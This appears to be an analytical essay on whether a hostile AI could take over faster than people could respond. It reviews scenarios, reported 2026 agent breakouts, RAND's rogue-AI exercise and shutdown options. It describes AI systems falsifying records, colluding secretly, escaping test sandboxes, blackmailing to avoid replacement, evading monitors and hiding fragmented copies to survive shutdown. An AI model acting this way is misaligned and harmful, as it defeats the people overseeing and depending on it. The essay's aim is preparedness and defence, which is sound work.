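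Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will change much more slowly, and that this slower change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They take self-improving AI seriously enough to want early warnings of it. They point out that most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and that AI has improved much faster at these than at open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If this result is a better guide than METR's estimate, people have more time than the AI Futures Project thinks.

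Slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals leaves a hostile AI with less to control, but slow regulation gives it more time to act. The AI Futures Project also argues that the pace of adoption depends on the most eager users, not the most cautious ones. Many doctors, for example, were asking ChatGPT about treatments without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. An AI company is even freer to use its own AI for research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

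### Why a fast takeoff need not mean a fast attack

People who ask how much time is left may have different dates in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several, including when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the point of no return), when AI systems are clearly in charge (the visible takeover), and when everyone is dead.

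Patel conflated some of these when he introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that people would probably not all be dead by then, but that they would probably have lost control to misaligned AI systems unless companies slowed down substantially.

Even if the takeoff lasted only months, preparing an attack could still take years. A faster takeoff would not make the attack itself faster. Missiles would take half an hour to arrive whether the AI had become superintelligent in six months or in 30 years.

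A fast takeoff leaves people less time to prepare. If 30 years separated human-level AI from superintelligence, researchers could study many generations of increasingly capable systems and learn from their mistakes. Six months might not be enough time to finish studying the first mistake before superintelligence arrived. A fast takeoff therefore supports premise 4, but it gives little support to premise 2, which is about how long the attack would take.

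### Several hundred million ordinary minds

In 2022, Karnofsky argued that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In his argument, each AI can do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer, and the danger comes from the number of AIs.

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumed that a human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. A developer that used the same amount of computing to run copies could run them for:

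10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

Three hundred million copies of an AI working for a year would equal about 6 per cent of the world's five billion people of working age, and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more cheaply, so their numbers might reach billions.

A reader objected that a company might spend almost all its money on training and have none left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that a company that had raised that much for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. This is a fair answer, though both figures in the calculation are very uncertain. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing, there would be three million copies, the size of a large company's workforce rather than a large country's population.

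Karnofsky also assumes that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. In the scenario, they mostly behave well at first. Companies buy more of them because they are useful, and put them to work in offices, factories and perhaps armies. An open revolt at this stage would fail, because people could shut down or bomb the few places that held most of the servers. So the AI systems would need servers somewhere safe.

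AI systems might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting buildings and servers for them. The rentals would be in those people's names, so the authorities would have little reason to look inside. Or the AI systems might stay in their developer's data centre and falsify the records to hide that they were working for themselves rather than the company. From either base, they could earn money, recruit more allies and develop weapons. Once they had enough, AI systems around the world would act together.

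A separate base would be harder to hide than this suggests. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so it could run ten of Karnofsky's copies. A million copies would need 100,000 chips, which would use about 70 megawatts even without cooling, more than 50,000 American homes use. The electricity company would notice such a large customer, but it could not tell what the computers were working on. An AI that falsified a developer's records would not need to hide a data centre, because it would be using one that people already knew about.

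Karnofsky expects people to see some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a civil war or revolution. These have warning signs too, yet people still start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. For example, protests had been spreading in Iran for months when the CIA concluded, in August 1978, that the country was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation, and the shah fled the following January.

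Rebels usually hold back because none of them knows how many others will join in. Copies of an AI might coordinate much more easily, since they could share a goal and agree on a date. But a company can record everything its AI systems write to one another, which the shah's police could not do with every conversation in Tehran.

Another reader pointed out that people, too, would start fighting when they saw a takeover coming, and that almost all of them would be on the same side. The reader doubted that AI systems with even slightly different goals would stay united. Karnofsky thought there was a reasonable chance that the systems would have similar goals if developers built them in similar ways, but he did not claim to know. The assumption that the systems would stay united is the weakest part of the scenario, because if 300 million of them distrusted one another, many would warn people about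 the others.

### Stuxnet instead of Skynet

"Stuxnet, not Skynet", an essay by the pseudonymous writer Roko, describes a quiet conspiracy led by a superintelligence. Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian nuclear plant, while showing technicians normal readings.

In Roko's story, an AI company relies on an AI adviser that it doesn't really understand. The advice is so good that the company keeps the adviser secret from its competitors. The adviser breaks into those competitors' systems and installs copies of itself, so what look like several rival systems are really one. Some companies become frightened and switch theirs off, but they fall behind. The AI gets permission to build useful robots, and within a few years the United States, China and Russia all depend on them. By this time, the AI controls what appears on the screens that people use to check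 on it.

Roko calls killing everyone "boring" once the AI already controls the robots and the laboratories. Roko compares it to what people have done to chimpanzees, which are now endangered largely because people have destroyed their forests, hunted them and given them diseases, none of which required an impressive weapon.

The story would work whether it took months or 20 years. More time helps people only if they use it to cooperate, and in the story they compete instead. Roko even suggests that a takeoff lasting a few hours might be safer in one respect, provided researchers had already done a lot of safety work, because rival groups would have no time to notice it and start racing.

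The real Stuxnet gives some reason to hope that people would have warning. It fooled the technicians at Natanz for months and ruined about 1,000 centrifuges, but it also spread to computers outside the plant. In June 2010, a small security company in Belarus found it while investigating a customer's computer that kept restarting. The worm's makers had planned the deception carefully, but this side effect exposed it. An AI that secretly controlled every major AI company would have many side effects that could expose it, although people might be relying on that same AI to investigate them.

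### The takeover in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives a dated scenario that shows how a fast attack could follow slow preparation. It has two endings. In the one where the developers keep racing, safety staff at the leading American company find evidence in the autumn of 2027 that its best research AI is working against them. Somebody leaks this to the press. The committee in charge reviews the evidence, worries that China is only a few months behind, and decides to carry on.

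The AI then designs a successor that is loyal to it. In 2028 the successor advises the government and runs a fast-growing robot economy. In 2029 it reaches an agreement with its Chinese counterpart, which the two countries celebrate as a peace deal. In mid-2030, when it no longer needs people, it uses biological weapons that have already spread unnoticed. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

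The attack in this story is as fast as the strong conclusion of the argument from speed requires, but it depends on a weapon that nobody has today, and the preparation takes almost three years. Newspapers carry a warning at the very beginning, but the people who could act on it don't, because they are more afraid of losing a race.

The scenario describes one path out of a great many, so it is not evidence that any of this will happen. In its other ending, a different vote in the autumn of 2027 leads the company to switch to safer systems, and people survive. But the story doesn't depend on anyone being unaware that AI had become powerful.

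### Whether weaker systems would fail first

Sceptics have a good reply to all these stories, which is that many AIs too weak to take over the world will come before one that can. Some of those will be reckless or overconfident enough to try, and everybody will see them fail. People will then take the danger seriously while the systems are still fairly weak.

Suppose that developers build ten generations of AI before one could succeed, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of making a clumsy attempt that people notice. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one warning is:

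1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

That is reassuring, but the chances that each generation will try may not be independent. If one generation waits because it sees that an early attempt would fail, the next will probably do the same. In the extreme case, where either all of them try or none does, the probability of a warning is only 30 per cent. The AI systems most likely to give a warning are those that are bad at judging their own chances of success. As systems get better at planning a takeover, they will probably also get better at judging when not to attempt one.

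An incident in 2026 was roughly the kind of warning that sceptics expect. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work separately on a very hard hacking test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Basu, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026). The agents were trying to beat the test, not to take over anything. They often recognised that attacking real companies was outside their task, but one wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

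Investigators found only a handful of agents that considered telling OpenAI, and none that did. A conspiracy of 1,200 people would almost certainly have had an informer. This weakens the hope that AI systems will report one another, although the agents were probably too similar for their silence to count as 1,200 separate decisions.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In May, nearly two months before the main attack, its agents were already hijacking accounts at Hugging Face and looking for weaknesses, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted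 days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company took a week to notice the breakout.

Much of the evidence was in writing, but the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 29 working weeks to read at a minute each. The outside investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and Basu reports that these AI readers sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. Some of the hacking agents had also learned to disguise one command as another, which altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined.

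People responded once they understood what had happened. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to Muncaster's news article *OpenAI* (2026). It slowed the development of its most advanced models while it improved its safeguards, and more than 100 companies signed a letter about the threat of AI-powered cyberattacks. So a failed early attempt can change what a developer does, as the sceptics predict. But a warning that slows one company may not slow its competitors. METR estimated that by November Anthropic was moving twice as fast as it used to.

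Christiano thinks a more capable group of agents might not be caught in time. In his scenario, as Häggström summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), agents inside an AI company could take control of the company and copy themselves out of it. Billions of copies could then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did a little of this when they organised themselves and got out of their test environment, but breaking into one company is very far from governing a country.

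Tests have produced warnings too. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into a fictional office, where many of them were willing to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. UK AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack gave another warning in 2026. Neither test hurt anyone, which is a big advantage over waiting for real attacks. But tests give weaker warning when models suspect they are being tested, because they may behave well only while they think somebody is watching.

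These incidents and tests make it hard to believe that a takeover would be the first sign of trouble. The agents and models of 2025 and 2026 deceived people, attacked outsiders and worked together in secret, and people found out about all of it. But this doesn't show that people would catch a careful AI with a long-term plan. The systems that were caught were mostly trying to finish a task that day, and had little reason to wait ten years before acting.

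### When an AI has no need to hurry

A hostile AI needs to act fast only if people know it is hostile, because it then has to win before they can stop it. If nobody suspects it, it can wait for robots to improve, for companies to install it in more places, and for the people who remember how to work without it to retire.

Waiting has a price, though, because each month brings another chance of discovery. Suppose that people have a 2 per cent chance of uncovering the plan in any given month. The chance that the AI stays hidden is:

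after one year: 0.98¹² ≈ 78 per cent

after ten years: 0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 9 per cent

At that rate, a ten-year conspiracy would nearly always fail, and an AI that could prepare in one year would have a much better chance than one that needed ten. If the monthly chance of detection were only 0.1 per cent, the AI would have an 89 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years. An AI would therefore have less need to hurry if people were bad at noticing its plot.

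The monthly chance of detection might also fall as the plot went on. People already use AI to read what other AI systems write, because there is too much for people to read. If the AI reading the messages is a copy of the one sending them, or has been compromised by it, more monitoring may help very little.

An AI might not need to stay hidden if people could not manage without it. Suppose people depend on it as heavily as they do in Yampolskiy's scenario, and officials then find signs that it is dishonest. Switching it off would certainly cause a disaster, stopping payments, deliveries and hospital systems that day, while leaving it on might be harmless. The risk would be disputed, and the AI could argue that the evidence was misleading. The officials could easily spend months asking for more evidence, and the AI could help them look for it without losing anything.

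## Whether people could respond in time

An AI that people depend on could keep officials asking for more evidence for months, but only until it attacked. Premise 5 of the argument from speed is that people could not respond in time once the attack began. They would have to detect the attack, work out who or what was behind it, decide what to do, act, and check that the action had worked.

response time = detecting + attributing + deciding + acting + checking

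Suppose, as an example, that these steps take one hour, one week, two hours, 12 hours and one day. The week is for attribution, which took that long in the scenario of a RAND exercise about rogue AI agents. Done one after another, the steps take 207 hours, or more than eight days, though in practice they can overlap. Detecting the attack and deciding instantly would save only three hours, while acting without knowing who the attacker was would save a week.

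### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In each two-hour run, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

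The story starts just after a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attack came from AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they have not said what they want.

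The attack in this story was easy to detect because people had died. A quieter attack could go unnoticed for much longer. For example, OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice that its own agents had broken out.

Attribution caused the most trouble. In every run, the players argued about who was responsible, and the best response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop it spreading. The United States could hardly ask for China's close cooperation while mobilising against it.

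A hostile AI could make this worse by planting evidence in American systems that pointed to China, and evidence in Chinese systems that pointed to the United States. The false evidence would only have to keep the two governments suspicious of each other for as long as the attack lasted, even if it could not survive a long investigation.

The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government could start all of these before identifying the attacker.

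Fear of further attacks made the players favour more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. They wanted to know how much those measures would harm the economy and society, but they had no estimates. Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, but could not agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some thought this would help, while others worried that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

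The players had just as much difficulty working out how to act. In every run they wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them abroad, that made and ran those systems. Some players pointed out that a software off switch might not work on a machine the attacker already controlled, so the switch would have to be physical. One group realised that the AI might also have compromised the telephone and data networks they planned to use to organise the shutdown.

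Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents. This is weaker evidence for premise 5 than it sounds, because RAND wrote a story in which the agents had already spread everywhere. Nobody played the AI, and the script determined that attribution would take a week. But the story was set only 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world much like that of 2025, so most of the gaps the players found in plans, authority and equipment were real.

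### Why "just switch it off" works for one data centre

If a hostile AI runs in a single data centre, people can cut the grid connection, stop the backup generators and unplug the network cables. Thinking faster would not help the AI much unless it could deceive the staff or had robots to guard the switches.

Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) explains why this would probably fail in the worst cases. Leading models already run in several data centres, and an AI that wanted to avoid a shutdown could copy itself to more. Suppose that it is running in 100 of them, and that people have a 99 per cent chance of closing any one of them in time. If the chances are independent, the probability of closing them all is:

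0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

People would probably miss at least one data centre. If they then turned the others back on, the AI could return to them. A model that takes 13 minutes to copy, like the one-terabyte example earlier, could spread from one data centre to 100 in about an hour and a half. To prevent this, people would have to keep every suspect data centre switched off until they had found the last copy, without knowing how many copies there were.

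Officials would also find it much harder to order a shutdown. Closing one data centre inconveniences its customers, but closing 100 could disrupt essential services in many countries, and some of the buildings would be outside the officials' control.

The AI's need for advanced chips helps the defenders somewhat, because most of those chips are in big data centres. If governments knew where the centres were and had agreed on how to shut them down, they might stop most of the AI's computation even if they missed a few small copies.

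### Nuclear explosions in space

Some people have proposed more drastic measures against an AI that had spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer told Vox that people suggest "these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

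The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The explosions would not flatten cities, but each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics by creating high voltages in wires. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up:

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

This could destroy the small components connected to it. However, a building with metal siding and no windows would cut the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help them survive.

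One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets a weak pulse. The pulse exceeds three-quarters of its full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, while the contiguous United States covers about eight million.

8,000,000 / 100,000 = 80 explosions

Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each pulse, and nobody knows how long that takes. An AI that survived the first few explosions might move or strike back before the next one.

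Vermeer lists four things that would have to be true for the plan to work:

1. The pulses would do enough damage to the electronics the AI needs.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and keep fighting.
4. Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.

Nobody can properly test the first condition without setting off a real pulse. The third is doubtful too, because the pulses might do more damage to power lines than to chips inside buildings. A data centre could then run on its diesel generators for days, while people lost their electricity, water pumps and telephones. As for the fourth, the explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war to any country that had not agreed to them in advance. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that if people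 knew where the AI was, they would probably do better to cut off its power.

### Shutting down the internet

Another option is to shut down the internet so that the AI's copies could not spread or coordinate. The internet has no central switch because engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down.

The first targets routing. Networks use the border gateway protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the biggest network companies withdrew all their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control almost all of those companies, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up new routes through machines it already controlled.

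It might be easier to attack the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep their own copies of recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for up to a day, whereas Slammer infected most of its targets in ten minutes. The AI could also bypass the system by saving the numerical addresses it needed beforehand.

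The most thorough method is to disconnect the cables. More than 1,000 exchange points link the world's networks, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Closing the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and cutting the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private cables and satellites would still carry some traffic, so this would slow the AI without cutting off all contact between its copies.

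Any of these methods would also cut off the people trying to stop the AI. Banks, factories, emergency services and armed forces all rely on the internet, and engineers would have to search for infected computers without it. None of the methods would remove the AI from any infected computer. An internet shutdown would mainly give people more time, which would help only if they had already prepared a way to use it.

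### AI that hunts AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with other programs. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the AI. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would break into infected machines and delete the hostile AI.

The hunter AI would have a big advantage in computing power, because it could have whole data centres to itself while the hostile AI might have to run on whatever machines it could steal. But to beat a clever opponent on machines that opponent controlled, the hunter would need much of the same freedom and skill. If its developers limited it enough to be sure of controlling it, it might lose, but otherwise they might end up with two dangerous AI systems. Digital vermin could also get out of control, and the hostile AI could exploit any off switch built into them.

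Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the nuclear and internet options, though they remain highly speculative. Unlike those options, they would not necessarily cripple the societies they were meant to protect. They would also remove much of the delay that makes premise 5 plausible, because programs can detect an intruder and act against it without waiting for people to decide.

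### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

The best reply to premise 5 is that a defence does not have to run at human speed. People can decide before a crisis what a machine should do, and the machine can then act without waiting for a meeting like the one described earlier, in which ministers talked for an hour while the AI had days to think. Stock markets have used such safeguards for decades, and one seems to have worked within five seconds during the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010.

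That afternoon, a large investment company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program kept its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings. This made the market look busy when there were hardly any real buyers, and prices fell very quickly.

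At 2:45:28 p.m., a computer at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. According to *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020), prices had stabilised when trading resumed. They began to recover soon afterwards.

The exchange's software had detected that the next sales could set off a chain of others. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed none of them, according to IFM, a financial education organisation. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave buyers a chance to come back. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but members of an official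 advisory committee also thought it had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. They warned that five seconds might be too short if major news was moving the market.

Finding out who had caused the fall was the slowest part of the response, and the pause did not depend on it. Official investigators took nearly five months to publish their findings, and almost five years passed before the US government charged a British trader with manipulating the market that day. Every trade in these contracts had to go through the exchange, so the exchange could stop them all at once. A false alarm would have halted trading for only five seconds. Most of the traders also wanted an orderly market and would buy if the price was low enough, so the pause only had to give them time.

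The pause protected only one market, though. The New York Stock Exchange did not pause, and share prices kept falling until about 2:47. Some shares in well-known companies briefly sold for a penny. A safeguard against a spreading AI would have the same problem if some countries or companies disconnected their computers and others did not.

A hostile AI would also look for ways around the safeguard. It could learn the threshold for an automatic shutdown and stay just below it. Or it could trigger shutdowns deliberately, so that the defenders repeatedly cut off their own hospitals and eventually disabled the safeguard in frustration. People could keep some of the triggers secret and test the safeguard against AI systems that try to beat it, but a fixed rule is still easier to get around than an opponent that learns.

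### Whether defending AIs would stay loyal

Unlike a fixed rule, defending AIs could adapt. They could examine millions of messages for signs of an attack, repair flaws and disconnect infected computers, all as fast as the attacker. In every run of the Robot Insurgency exercise, at least some players thought people would need AI to defend against attacks like this one.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky objects that the defending AIs might join the attack. If most AI systems had goals that conflicted with people's and were willing to cooperate with each other, spreading them among many companies and governments would not create a balance of power. Karnofsky thinks the outcome would then depend on how the AIs' total number and resources compared with people's.

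*Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* questions whether AIs would cooperate against people, as Karnofsky openly assumes. An AI attacking people would also have trouble getting other AIs to trust its promises, since it would be breaking its promises to people. But when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators found none that had reported the others, so it would be unwise to count on some AIs warning people.

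People could reduce the risk by using defenders from different developers, with different training, and giving each one only a few powers. For example, a defender might be able to disconnect a computer but not to reconnect it or give orders to another defender. If it changed sides, it could still cause an outage, but it could not hand over the network. The simplest defences, such as a filter that blocks a known attack, have no goals, so they cannot change sides. A sensible system would probably use simple rules where they are good enough and keep capable AIs for work that needs judgement.

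### When regaining control is costly and when it is impossible

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University tried to fit these measures into one plan. The paper divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. A response plan is useful only for the first kind. For the second, people have to act in advance to change the conditions that would make recovery impossible.

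Gruetzemacher divides damaging incidents into accidents and attacks. In an accident, AI systems might set one another off so quickly that people lose control, much as the trading programs did in 2010, even though none of them is hostile. Automatic circuit breakers suit these cases because separating the systems usually stops the trouble. In an attack, a hostile AI would adapt, so people would need increasingly severe measures and would have to keep each one in place until they were sure it had worked.

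| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one data centre | Automatic off switches, checks by people | Closer monitoring, isolating systems, defending AIs |
| Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns, dividing up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
| Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Turning off power and production, despite catastrophic harm |

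The severest measures could harm billions of people by interrupting medicine, food and water. Gruetzemacher proposes using each level only when the incident threatens to do about as much damage as the response. A simple version of this rule, which assumes that the response would succeed, is to act when:

chance of disaster × harm from disaster > harm from the response

Suppose the disaster would do 100 units of harm and an emergency shutdown would do 20. Officials should order the shutdown if they think the chance of disaster is above 20 per cent. If hospitals and food suppliers had prepared well enough to reduce the shutdown's harm to 2 units, any chance above 2 per cent would justify it. Officials could then act on much weaker evidence, and therefore much sooner. This is probably the most useful idea in the framework, because ordinary emergency supplies can shorten the response time to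 an AI attack.

Checking that the AI is gone may take longest. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits a copy of itself into pieces and hides them on people's phones and home computers. A small program monitors the news and puts the AI back together when governments start lifting the emergency measures. The AI would run slowly, but it would know why its first attempt had failed. The only sure remedy might be to keep the networks off or replace the equipment, but after months of hardship, few governments would want to do either if the AI seemed to be gone.

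Believers in the strong form of premise 5 would put any attack by a superintelligence in the impossible category. Gruetzemacher argues that whether an attack belongs there depends partly on what people have built beforehand. Some obstacles are physical or mathematical, and an AI could not get past them just by being clever. For example, robots could have hardware that requires regular permission from a human-controlled system, and power stations could have manual shutdowns that can't be blocked over a network.

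*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to an earlier RAND paper along the same lines, is more doubtful. It points out that Stuxnet got into a plant that was not connected to the internet, and that even excellent encryption fails if someone gives away the password. It also warns that security improvements could take years, which would be too slow if AI abilities rose quickly. But it accepts that some of this work might succeed, and that any success would also protect against people who used AI to seize power.

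### What governments had prepared by late 2026

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found that governments had no common framework for dealing with an AI that had escaped control, and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Without a threshold, officials would first have to argue about whether the situation was an emergency.

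The most relevant step since then came in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Players in every run of the Robot Insurgency exercise had asked for something like this. The channel would address part of the attribution problem, because each government could quickly tell the other that it was not attacking and share what it knew. But on 12 November the channel was still under development, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

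A hotline also helps only if the people at each end believe what they hear. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need to make a habit of talking before an emergency. An AI that could imitate voices and forge documents would make that habit even more important.

Companies have also been making plans, though partly for a different problem. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on the industry's preparations for its worst cases. A plan for dealing with an angry public after a disaster would do little to prevent the disaster.

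Public knowledge of emergency supplies is just as patchy. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have worked out ways to feed people after a global catastrophe, but that no government has acted on their findings. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for helping the country withstand disasters, but outsiders can't tell whether its plans would cope with a nationwide loss of power or networks. Governments may be keeping better plans secret. That would make sense, since a hostile AI could read published plans, but secret plans would work poorly if hospitals and power companies had never heard of them.

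### What nobody could improvise

Some parts of a response can wait until an attack begins. Once officials know where the AI is, for example, they can choose which networks to close first. Other parts would take longer to arrange than the attack might last, or would rely on systems the attack had already disabled.

Off switches are the clearest example of a safeguard that has to be in place before an attack. Nobody could fit physical switches to millions of robots and vehicles during the week they were attacking people, so manufacturers would have to build them in. Manual controls, like the ones Ukrainian engineers used to end the 2015 blackout, would also have to be installed in advance.

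Governments would also need to settle in advance who can order a shutdown, on what evidence, and which companies must obey. Otherwise the AI could move to another country while lawyers were still arguing over these questions. The people giving and receiving the orders would need equipment, distributed in advance, that lets them communicate without the public networks.

AIs used for defense would need their own computers and long testing by people trying to make them change sides. Investigators would need records of normal network activity to identify who was behind an attack and check that it was over. Those records would have to be collected beforehand and stored where an intruder could not alter them. Food, medicine and backup power also take months or years to put in place, and without them leaders might not dare to order a shutdown.

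These preparations would be useful against hackers, terrorists, solar storms and ordinary accidents, so governments don't have to expect an AI rebellion to justify paying for them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes.

A hostile AI with years to prepare could study all of these measures, and people might even have asked it to help design them, so there is good reason to start with the parts that need little or no software, such as switches, stores of food and engineers who can run a substation by hand. Agreeing on who may order a shutdown, and practising it, might take a few months. Replacing a national power grid's controls could take a decade, and forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 do not think people have that long.
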